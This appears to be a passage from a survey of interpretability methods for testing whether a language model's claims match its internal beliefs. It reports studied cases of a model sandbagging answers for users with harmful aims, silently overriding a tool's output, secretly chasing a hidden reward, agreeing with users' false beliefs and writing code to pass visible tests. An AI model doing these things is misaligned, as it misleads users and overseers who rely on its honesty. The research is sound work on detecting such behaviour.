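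A more basic problem is that the model wasn't making a claim about the concept. The truth data consisted of finished sentences, such as "The capital of Japan is Osaka." The token after the full stop isn't a judgment of whether the sentence is true, so changing that token doesn't change a claim about Japan. To compare what a model knows with what it says, researchers need prompts where the next token is the model's answer.

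### Dividing a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used prompts of this kind. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe was the general truth direction from *Truth is Universal*, which still separated true from false statements under this instruction with an AUROC of 0.98. They used an SAE with 16,384 features to divide the probe's reading into parts:

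*w* · *h* ≈ *f*₁(*w* · *d*₁) + *f*₂(*w* · *d*₂) + …

Here *w* is the probe's direction, *h* is the activation, and *f*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are the strength and direction of feature *i*. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe, measured as the size of *w* · *d*ᵢ, and once by the answer's sensitivity to each feature, measured as the average size of the gradient of the margin between "True" and "False".

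The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 the answer is most sensitive to.

Ablating a set of 16 shared features changed 13 per cent of the answers, and ablating a set of 54 changed 27 per cent. Ablating probe-only sets changed about 6 per cent, and random sets about 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it. But ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the shared features.

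These results look like good evidence that the probe reads one thing and the model uses another. But Tiwari and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing 16 features, and the comparison points the other way:

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading, including activation | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
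| Alignment with the probe alone | 6.1% | 16% |
| Sensitivity of the answer alone | 5.4% | 6% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The most effective set of features was chosen using the probe, without information about the answer. Its 16 features contributed most to the probe's reading when weighted by their activations, and only 3 of them were also in the set chosen by alignment alone. A feature can point in almost the same direction as the probe but seldom fire. Ranking by sensitivity also ignores activation, which a dictionary lookup would multiply by the gradient. The small overlap between the rankings may therefore be due more to how the features were ranked than to the model.

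Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, about as many as removing the best set of 16 features. So the model uses what the probe reads for at least some answers. The other 82 per cent either didn't depend on that direction or had enough other support to stay the same.

The ablation seems to have removed a general leaning towards "True", so the changed answers don't show that the shared features hold the model's verdict on each statement. In a run with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Most changes had to go in that direction because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but 12 per cent of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4 per cent of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the ablation didn't make the model honest. A better test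 would replace the features' values with those from a statement with the opposite truth value, and check whether answers moved in both directions.

In another case, Tiwari and colleagues used an SAE to examine a published probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the task. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26 per cent of the probe's margin, and the rest was in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activations, so anyone who looked only at the features would have misjudged what the probe was reading.

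### Wrong answers to users with harmful aims

A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) examined a case where a model gives wrong answers to questions it normally gets right. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-option test. When each question came after a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Guessing would score about the same, whereas a model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero.

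The researchers tested whether the harmful purpose had changed which answer the model represented as right. They measured a "correct answer" feature on the words of each option. The feature was less active than before, but it was still more active on the right option in all but 7 per cent of cases, or about 9 questions. Even if the model got all of those questions wrong, the feature was more active on the right option in about 58 of the model's 67 wrong answers.

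The "correct answer" feature is better evidence of a belief-like state than most probe readings, because the model normally uses it to answer. Certain attention heads attend more to an option when "correct answer" is active there and a "need an answer" feature is active at the position where the model answers. The heads then copy the option's letter to that position.

These heads often attended to the wrong option themselves, so the researchers ruled out the explanation that the heads selected the right option and a later layer reversed the choice. They traced the problem to a feature that is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. Paired with features that detect harm, this refusal feature lowered attention, and in one head the effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction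 with "correct answer", so it interfered with the selection without erasing the information the heads normally use to select an option.

Steering against this single feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. General disruption would have left accuracy near 50 per cent, so information about the right answers must have been present. Steering only the queries used to select an option, in some middle-layer attention heads, worked just as well.

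The account is incomplete. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't consistently raise accuracy, though making the wrong option seem more harmful raised it to 81 per cent. The refusal feature also interacted with parts of the activation that the dictionary didn't capture. Before chat training, the model answered all the questions correctly despite the harmful purpose, but the researchers don't know whether chat training created the mechanism or adapted an existing one.

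So if the model wrongly picks option A under these conditions, its claim probably depends on the refusal feature and not on a belief that A is right.

### Separate machinery or one mechanism badly divided

Some studies find a much larger gap between probes and answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models about imaginary worlds where, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, probes recovered at least 96.9 per cent of the answers that the text supported, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 53 per cent of the time.

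Interventions on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the probed information is connected to the output. Reversing cause and effect in a question normally changes the model's next-token probabilities. Removing the activation direction that separates such pairs of questions eliminated 96 per cent of that difference on ordinary questions, while removing a random direction had no clear effect. Yet moving the activation along this direction didn't reliably change the answers. Replacing the whole state with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57 per cent of the answers the model had got wrong, but the replacement came from a layer close to the output, so it may have carried over a finished answer. Still, the failure to change answers with a single direction is weak evidence that a separate mechanism produces them, because that direction may be only part of what the model uses.

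Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found evidence for both views. Pandey measured which attention heads responded most differently to true and false statements, and which did so to users with right and wrong opinions. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, so the model seems to use mostly the same heads to detect a false statement and to deal with a mistaken user. But when Pandey silenced the shared heads, the model's rate of agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy at judging statements on their own barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent.

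Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. The result fits separate mechanisms for the two if the model doesn't use these heads to judge statements. It could also fit a single mechanism with backups that are enough for a plain question but not when a user insists. The same test on Qwen3-8B can't distinguish between these explanations, because that model's accuracy was 50 per cent before and after.

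Labels can also make one mechanism look like two. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both fired on "green" when a user asked for the colour of grass. They had similar labels, but only one changed the answer when suppressed, from "Green" to "Red". The other was connected to later features for writing colours as computer codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Without these further tests, someone might have concluded that the model represents the colour of grass in one place and names it from another.

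A graph can also mislead if it covers only one of several routes to the answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour comes from many competing mechanisms that can do the same job. So a feature missing from the token's graph may still be able to support the answer, and calling it "probe-only" would be premature. Palit and colleagues found that their graphs varied between prompts, but the features that best predicted a probe's score recurred 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

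The evidence that a model uses entirely separate machinery for knowing the truth and saying it is therefore weak. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the features with the largest effects also contributed to the probe's reading, and Palit and colleagues found the most sharing where their conclusion required the least. But bad division doesn't explain the harmful-purpose study well either. In that study, the same state marked the right answer whether or not the model gave it, and a different feature determined whether the model used that state. This suggests a third possibility, in which knowing and saying share a state and a switch controls its influence on the answer.

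### An experiment that would tell them apart

All three explanations allow a probe and an answer to disagree under pressure, so finding more such disagreements won't show which one is right. They make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the truth state in an honest run. If the machinery is separate, the answer should stay the same.

A researcher could start with statements that a model judges correctly when asked plainly but often misjudges when a user wants a particular answer. The model should answer "A" for true and "B" for false in half the prompts, and the reverse in the other half, so that a state representing the letter can't pass for one representing the truth. The experiment then has two parts:

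1. In a middle layer, find the small subspace that, when swapped between runs on a true and a false statement, reverses what a truth probe reads in *later* layers. A probe at the same layer and position would be no use, because the swap could change its reading directly. Check whether the swap also reverses the answer.
2. Find the small subspace that, when swapped between an honest and a pressured run, changes whether the model answers correctly. Check whether the swap also changes the later truth readings.

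| Explanation | Swap the truth state in an honest run | Swap the state that separates honest from pressured runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machinery | Truth reading changes, answer doesn't | Answer changes, truth reading doesn't |
| One mechanism, badly divided | Both change | Both change |
| Shared state with a switch | Both change | Answer changes, truth reading doesn't |

Working with subspaces avoids depending on a dictionary's features. The researcher should also swap random subspaces of the same size, test on new statements, and remove each subspace in an ordinary run to check that the swap hasn't activated a dormant pathway. If swapping the truth state left the answer unchanged, the researcher would still have to rule out backup mechanisms before concluding that the machinery is separate.

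Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, ran a similar experiment on a simpler problem. They told models, "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," and asked either what Anna thinks or what colour the cup is. A small subspace at the colour word held the answer to both questions. The subspace they found using only belief questions controlled answers about reality 89 to 95 per cent as well.

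A different subspace, at the end of the question, determined which colour the model gave. When Steele and colleagues copied it from a prompt about another object in another colour, the model switched between the believed and the real colour of the original cup every time, and never gave the other object's colour. Removing the subspace for belief from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B cut correct answers about belief from 96 per cent to zero, while removing random subspaces had almost no effect.

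They also trained a probe at the colour word to tell whether the colour came from Anna's belief or from reality. The probe was perfectly accurate in nearly every layer, even though the subspace that controlled the answer there didn't distinguish between the two. A researcher who relied on the probe would have looked in the wrong place for what switches the answer between belief and reality.

This is the pattern expected of a shared state with a switch. However, the prompt supplied both colours, and the main tests used a few simple templates on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Keeping track of what Anna thinks may also differ from deciding whether to tell a user the truth. To settle the dispute about knowing and saying, researchers would need to run the swaps on facts that a model recalls from its weights while it is under pressure to answer falsely.

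## Translating activations into sentences

A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations. It can write the candidate propositions itself, whereas dictionary lookups, attribution graphs and truth probes need someone to write them.

A sentence can express a proposition because grammar shows how its concepts fit together. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same concepts, so a list of active features could be identical for both. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to explain its test of whether a description contains more than the topic. Sentences can also include "not" and "if", and can distinguish "Austin is the capital" from "The user thinks Austin is the capital". But a language model can write a fluent, specific sentence even when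 the activation doesn't contain that information.

### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the saved activation *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

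new *h* = *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|

The oracle then processes the result like any other part of its prompt and answers in words.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions given to the model before a conversation. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the activations, a task that needs no labels. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on an H100 chip.

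An oracle might do well by working out the surrounding text and answering from that, which researchers call text inversion, so Karvonen and colleagues also tested information that wasn't in the text. They trained models on biographies of invented people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained copy of the model. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. These scores are low, but the models themselves may not have stored the facts robustly, since they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

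Oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty, so they often give an answer even when they have little evidence for it. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), an oracle had to name a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never write. It was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases remained.

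The question can also suggest an answer. An early Claude Opus 4.6 was treating some English speakers as Russian, and nobody would have thought to ask an oracle about this before it was discovered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if someone had asked, the oracle could have guessed a plausible answer from the question alone.

### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different kind of verbalizer in that case, a natural language autoencoder, which needs no question. It consists of two language models that they train together:

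1. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. It receives an activation in place of one word's embedding in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages describing it.
2. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and estimates the original activation.

If *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the estimate, the reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between them:

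loss = average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained. To calculate it, they divide the loss, which is the reconstruction error, by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. For example, if the reconstructions have an error of 0.15 and guessing the average has an error of 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

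The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because the loss depends on it only through the words it samples. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and training makes the descriptions that gave smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

When training started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. To solve this with a warm start, the researchers cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the reconstructions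 typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models they tested, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from its style keep the descriptions in normal English. But Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so the verbalizer begins by learning what Claude would guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

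They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in all five standard runs on small artificial datasets. The reconstructor relied on certain false wordings that helped a separately trained reconstructor much less. Those datasets used fixed templates, which probably makes a code easier to develop than in ordinary text.

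### An answer the tool did not return

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The model might have made this claim because it misread the tool's output, calculated the answer itself, or set out to deceive the user about what the tool had returned. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. References to deception and to something being incorrect appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

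They checked this account with an attribution graph, which doesn't use the verbalizer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the problem. When the model gave its answer, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's output. The feature for "ends in 91" also outweighed the one for "ends in 92".

This match is close to complete. Two quite different methods support the conclusion that the claim "491" depends on the model's own earlier calculation. The graph supplies the evidence of dependence, but its features represent only the last two digits, so the full proposition comes from the descriptions. An ablation would make the match stronger. If the answer depends on the earlier calculation, suppressing the features for 91 should change it to 492. It is also unclear why the model gave its earlier result instead of the tool's. It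 may have represented the tool's answer as wrong, or it may simply give more weight to answers it has already calculated.

### Editing a description

The reconstructor also lets a researcher intervene on a model by editing a sentence:

1. Take the verbalizer's description of an activation and change the relevant words.
2. Run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor.
3. Subtract the first result from the second to get a difference vector, Δ.
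4. Rescale Δ and add it to the model's activation at the same token: *h* + α|*h*| × Δ/|Δ|, where α sets the strength.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on the couplet about the carrot, using Claude Opus 4.6. In the description of the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Steering with the difference worked about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, and one ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

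Each autoencoder covers only one layer, so some of the failures may mean only that the autoencoder was trained on the wrong one. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Haiku 3.5 consistently wrote "mouse" after the same replacement, but its autoencoder was trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

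Another weakness of the rhyme test is that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the difference vector might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. A test involving rewards avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the instructions before the conversation included a formula that gave a reward for even numbers. The model always chose an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward.

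According to the verbalizer's descriptions, even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions of the token at the end of the formula, and averaged the resulting difference vector over five descriptions. When they added this average vector at that token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Random vectors had less effect. The edit only turned a reward into a penalty, so it probably didn't promote odd numbers directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description had captured what the model believed about its situation before it chose a number.

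Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, interpret the result more cautiously. They accept that the state affected the choice, but it might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and the same steering would work on any of these. For matching, the first two are similar. If the model represents the instructions as true and acts on them, it has a belief-like state, and its answer rests on something written in the prompt. A tendency to write even numbers would be different, but a researcher could test for it by applying the same edit and asking which numbers earn a reward. If the answer changes too, the state probably represents the rule.

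Whether the model chose odd or even numbers also depended on small details of the prompt and on sampling settings, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Confabulated descriptions

Descriptions often include made-up details, an error researchers call confabulation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain it.

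Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and compare them with the text the model had been reading. Many claims were false, and the proportion stayed roughly the same as training improved the reconstructions. General themes were more reliable than names, quotations and other details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any conclusion with another method.

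Lek and colleagues found widespread confabulation in the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. When the researchers trained their own autoencoders for three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. The descriptions also became more useful to another model for telling a text from a very similar one.

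In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about somebody's real name, but it gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. This is a serious problem for matching, because "Dallas is in Texas" and "Dallas is in Oklahoma" have the same theme, so a description can get the theme right and still be wrong about the detail that determines the answer.

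The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether any single claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text also increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording brings it to the right activation, and that true claims do better only because they tend to bring it closest.

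Dingeto changed claims to false alternatives instead of deleting them. In the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. One possible reason for the result is that the activations didn't contain many of the details, since probes recovered specific facts from them about three times less accurately than the general topic.

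Lek and colleagues identify another limitation of the reconstruction loss. Many activations may fit the same description, and the reconstructor has to settle on one estimate. If all activations have length 1 and μ is the average of those that fit, the smallest possible expected error is

2 − 2|μ|

Suppose four activations are equally likely and point up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, whose average is also zero. The error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for this information.

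Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", a description that rules out "up" is now useful. On Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8 to 60.8 per cent, with about the same amount of useful information.

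### Claims about the model's own thinking

All these measurements compare a description with the text the model was reading. Anyone can check a transcript for a white jacket, but we have no similar record of the model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results on confabulation cover only claims about the text.

Reconstructing an activation from its description can't show that the whole description is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts. The first identifies a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to recover the activation, the second can be false without worsening the score. They contrast this with the swap of Texas for California, which could have proved the researchers' explanation wrong.

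The other signs of reliability also become weaker. A claim about the text is more likely to be true if it recurs over ten tokens, but a verbalizer could draw the same mistaken inference about the model's motives at every token. Broad themes aren't necessarily more reliable either, since a theme like "the model is planning to deceive" could also be a mistaken inference.

The verbalizer's own knowledge is a further problem. An activation might represent only Dallas, and the verbalizer might add that Dallas is in Texas because it learned that in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could go beyond what an activation contains. The invented biographies that Karvonen and colleagues used avoid this problem, because the oracle had never seen them and could only have read the facts from the activations. When a fact is well known, a reader can't tell from the description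 which of the two models supplied it.

Researchers should therefore treat the beliefs a description mentions as candidates and test them by patching. For beliefs that are harder to manipulate, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, they have to rely on cases where they control the conditions or already know the answer.

### Reading words instead of sentences

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say, either immediately or later in the text. Because the lens doesn't write sentences, it can't produce a made-up story.

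A Jacobian is a table showing how a small change in each number of one vector alters each number of another. The researchers calculated how changes to the residual stream at a given layer affect its final value, at the same position and later ones. The effect differs from one context to the next, so they averaged it over a thousand texts:

*J* = average of ∂(final vector)/∂(vector at this layer)

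The method reads an activation *h* by multiplying it by *J*, rescaling the result as the model normally would, and comparing it with the stored vector for every token. This gives a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by *J* and compares *h* with the stored vectors directly. It works well in late layers but less reliably in earlier ones, where the model represents information differently. The tuned lens trains a conversion for each layer to predict the model's final output, but it tends to show the final answer early, which makes it less useful for matching, where the intermediate steps matter most.

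In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The researchers could also use the lens to change the model's answers. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model answered "Soccer", which was also prominent in the lens. After the researchers swapped the soccer component for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby".

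They then divided the model's representations of concepts into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was swapped. This is good evidence that the lens reads something the model uses when it reports what it is thinking of, but weaker evidence about factual claims, which may rely on other information.

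One experiment shows that models use information the lens doesn't pick up. Given a passage where the next word should be an adjective, Sonnet 4.5 correctly chose "unacceptable". "Adjective" didn't appear in the lens, but it did when the researchers asked the model which part of speech should come next. So if "Texas" were missing from the lens, the model might still have used it to reach "Austin". The lens's output is also mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers, and the basic version covers only words that are single tokens.

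Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. The original gives every position equal weight, so some positions with very noisy gradients spoil the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also uses a modified backward pass and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original. It still uses a single table for each layer and still produces a list of words.

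## Matching every claim in a long answer

Most of the experiments so far explained one word at the end of a short prompt, but people usually ask models for much longer answers. Suppose a model writes 600 tokens containing 30 claims, and a researcher wants to know which belief-like state each claim depends on. The researcher has to find the claims, choose a decisive token for each, and apply one of the methods 30 times.

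### Cutting claims out of running text

Fact-checking systems such as FActScore and SAFE split an answer into short claims and search for evidence on each one. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence can yield tens of claims. The count of 30 therefore depends on how finely the system divides the text. For example, "Marie Curie, a native of Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911" contains at least three claims. A splitter might rewrite the last one as "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911."

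The rewritten claim is easier to check, but it no longer lines up with the tokens the model produced. To match the claim to an internal state, a researcher has to get back to the original text:

1. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns.
2. Mark the words in the answer that express the claim.
3. Find the decisive token among those words and record its logit margin over a rival.

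The token that settles an answer can come before the claim is complete. If a user asks where Curie came from, and the model replies "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie", the word "Warsaw" settles the answer before there is a claim to extract. The activation at the full stop is computed after "Warsaw", so a system that examines only that activation will miss the state that produced the word. Similarly, an answer that starts with "No" is settled before the model gives any reasons, and the reasons may depend on the "No" instead of the other way round.

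In other cases, the token that makes a claim true or false comes late in the phrase. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where the only wrong token may be the last one, "02".

### What 30 claims would take

The table gives separate rough estimates of the work needed to prepare each tool and to use it on each claim, assuming one rival token and three candidate propositions per claim. A forward pass is one run of the model over the answer. The only published figures are the training time for an activation oracle and the one to two hours it takes to read an attribution graph.

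| Method | Preparation, once per model | Computation for 30 claims | A person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lookup | Train and label dictionaries | 30 backward passes, then 300 forward passes to ablate ten features per claim | Read 300 labels: 2.5 hours |
| Attribution graphs | Train and label transcoders | 30,000 backward passes, for 1,000 features per claim | Read 30 graphs: 30 to 60 hours |
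| Contrast pairs | Label statements and train a probe | 180 short forward passes | Write 90 propositions: 1.5 hours |
| Verbalizer | Train it (10 hours on an H100 for an oracle on an 8-billion-parameter model) | 22,500 generated tokens, for five descriptions per claim | Read 150 descriptions: about 70 minutes |
| Patching and ablation | None | 270 forward passes, if the researcher knows where the state is | Write 180 source prompts: 6 hours |

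All the methods except contrast pairs also need one initial pass to save the activations. For Gemma-3-4B, the residual stream over 600 tokens is about 52 million numbers, or roughly 100 megabytes. The forward-pass counts are upper bounds, because a researcher can reuse the computation for tokens before the changed position and stop at the decisive token.

For a model of that size, an H100 should run 300 forward passes in only a few seconds. Attribution graphs need far more computation because finding all the edges into one feature takes a separate backward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has 235 active features per token, so a 600-token answer would contain about 141,000 active features, and a researcher has to choose which ones to trace.

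The main obstacle is the human time required. Contrast pairs and verbalizers need the least, but they also provide the least evidence, because they can't show that a claim depends on a proposition. Using a verbalizer to suggest candidates and patching to test them would take about seven hours for this one answer, but only if the researcher already knew which activations to patch. Trying all 34 layers at 20 token positions would take 680 runs for each candidate instead of one.

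The Jacobian lens takes little compute to use once someone has calculated it, and Anthropic has released ready-made versions of the improved J++ lens. But a researcher who looked at ten words from each layer at 30 decisive tokens would have 10,200 words to read. Language models could do some of this reading, as they already do when labelling features, but someone would then have to check their interpretations.

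### Warnings while the model writes

Obeso and colleagues developed a check that takes much less compute and runs while the model is writing. Their probe flags invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities. They chose entities over whole claims because an entity has clear boundaries in the text, so the probe can flag one before the sentence ends.

The probe's training data came from models' long, detailed answers to prompts on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence that each one was correct. The probe reads each token's activation at a layer about 95 per cent of the way through the model and calculates the probability *p* that the token belongs to an invented entity.

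Training initially scores every token. It gradually shifts to scoring only the token with the highest *p* in each entity:

loss = (1 − ω) × error over all tokens + ω × error of the highest score in each entity

Once the weight ω has risen from 0 to 1, the probe can succeed on a wrong birth date by giving a high score to "02" alone, but on a correct date it has to give every token a low score. The highest-scoring token may therefore be a useful first guess at the decisive one, though the researchers didn't design the probe for that purpose.

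On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71. A version of the probe trained together with a small set of extra weights inside the model reached 0.90. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of genuine entities, it caught 72 per cent of invented ones. It did about as well on medical questions, which weren't in its training data.

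Suppose each of the 30 claims contains one entity, and the model invented six of them. At that threshold, the better probe would catch about four of the six and wrongly flag two or three of the other 24. These rates are uncertain because the labels used to measure them contain mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 80.6 per cent of the errors but also flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities.

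Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes aren't reliable enough for deployment. In one test, they made the model stop and decline to answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. When this reduced false answers meaningfully, it also removed about half of the correct ones.

The probes can also miss errors that involve no invented entity, such as "Houston is the capital of Texas", where both places are real. The labelling system sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, and the probes did well on mathematics problems, so they probably detect more than made-up names. But Obeso and colleagues didn't train them to find false relationships in general.

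The probe's main limitation for matching is that it outputs a single number. A high score on "1911" suggests that the date may be wrong, but doesn't show whether the model represents another date as correct, has no information or took the date from the user. The probe also may not be detecting anything specific to the model that wrote the answer. When the researchers ran one model over another's text, its probe usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than the writing model's own probe. The activations in that test came from a model that was only reading the text, so they can't have caused the invented claims in it.

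A researcher could still use the probe to decide which claims to investigate. Reading attribution graphs for only the seven or so flagged claims would take 7 to 14 hours instead of 30 to 60. But this would miss true claims that the model made for a bad reason, such as agreeing with a user who happened to be right. The simpler probe is better for this purpose, because the version with extra weights slightly alters the model under investigation.

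### When the answer follows written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a claim may depend on a sentence the model wrote earlier. Suppose the working includes "Dallas is in Texas, so I need the capital of Texas", and the answer is "Austin". The position that produces "Austin" can get "Texas" from the written sentence, without the model recalling where Dallas is. The full chain then runs from an internal state to the written sentence, then to another internal state, and then to the claim.

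Written working complicates patching. If a researcher replaces Texas with California in the activations at "Dallas" but keeps the working, the model can still read "Texas" in it and will probably answer "Austin". To measure the full effect, the researcher has to have the model rewrite everything after "Dallas". Sampling is random, so this takes many runs.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured such effects for whole sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

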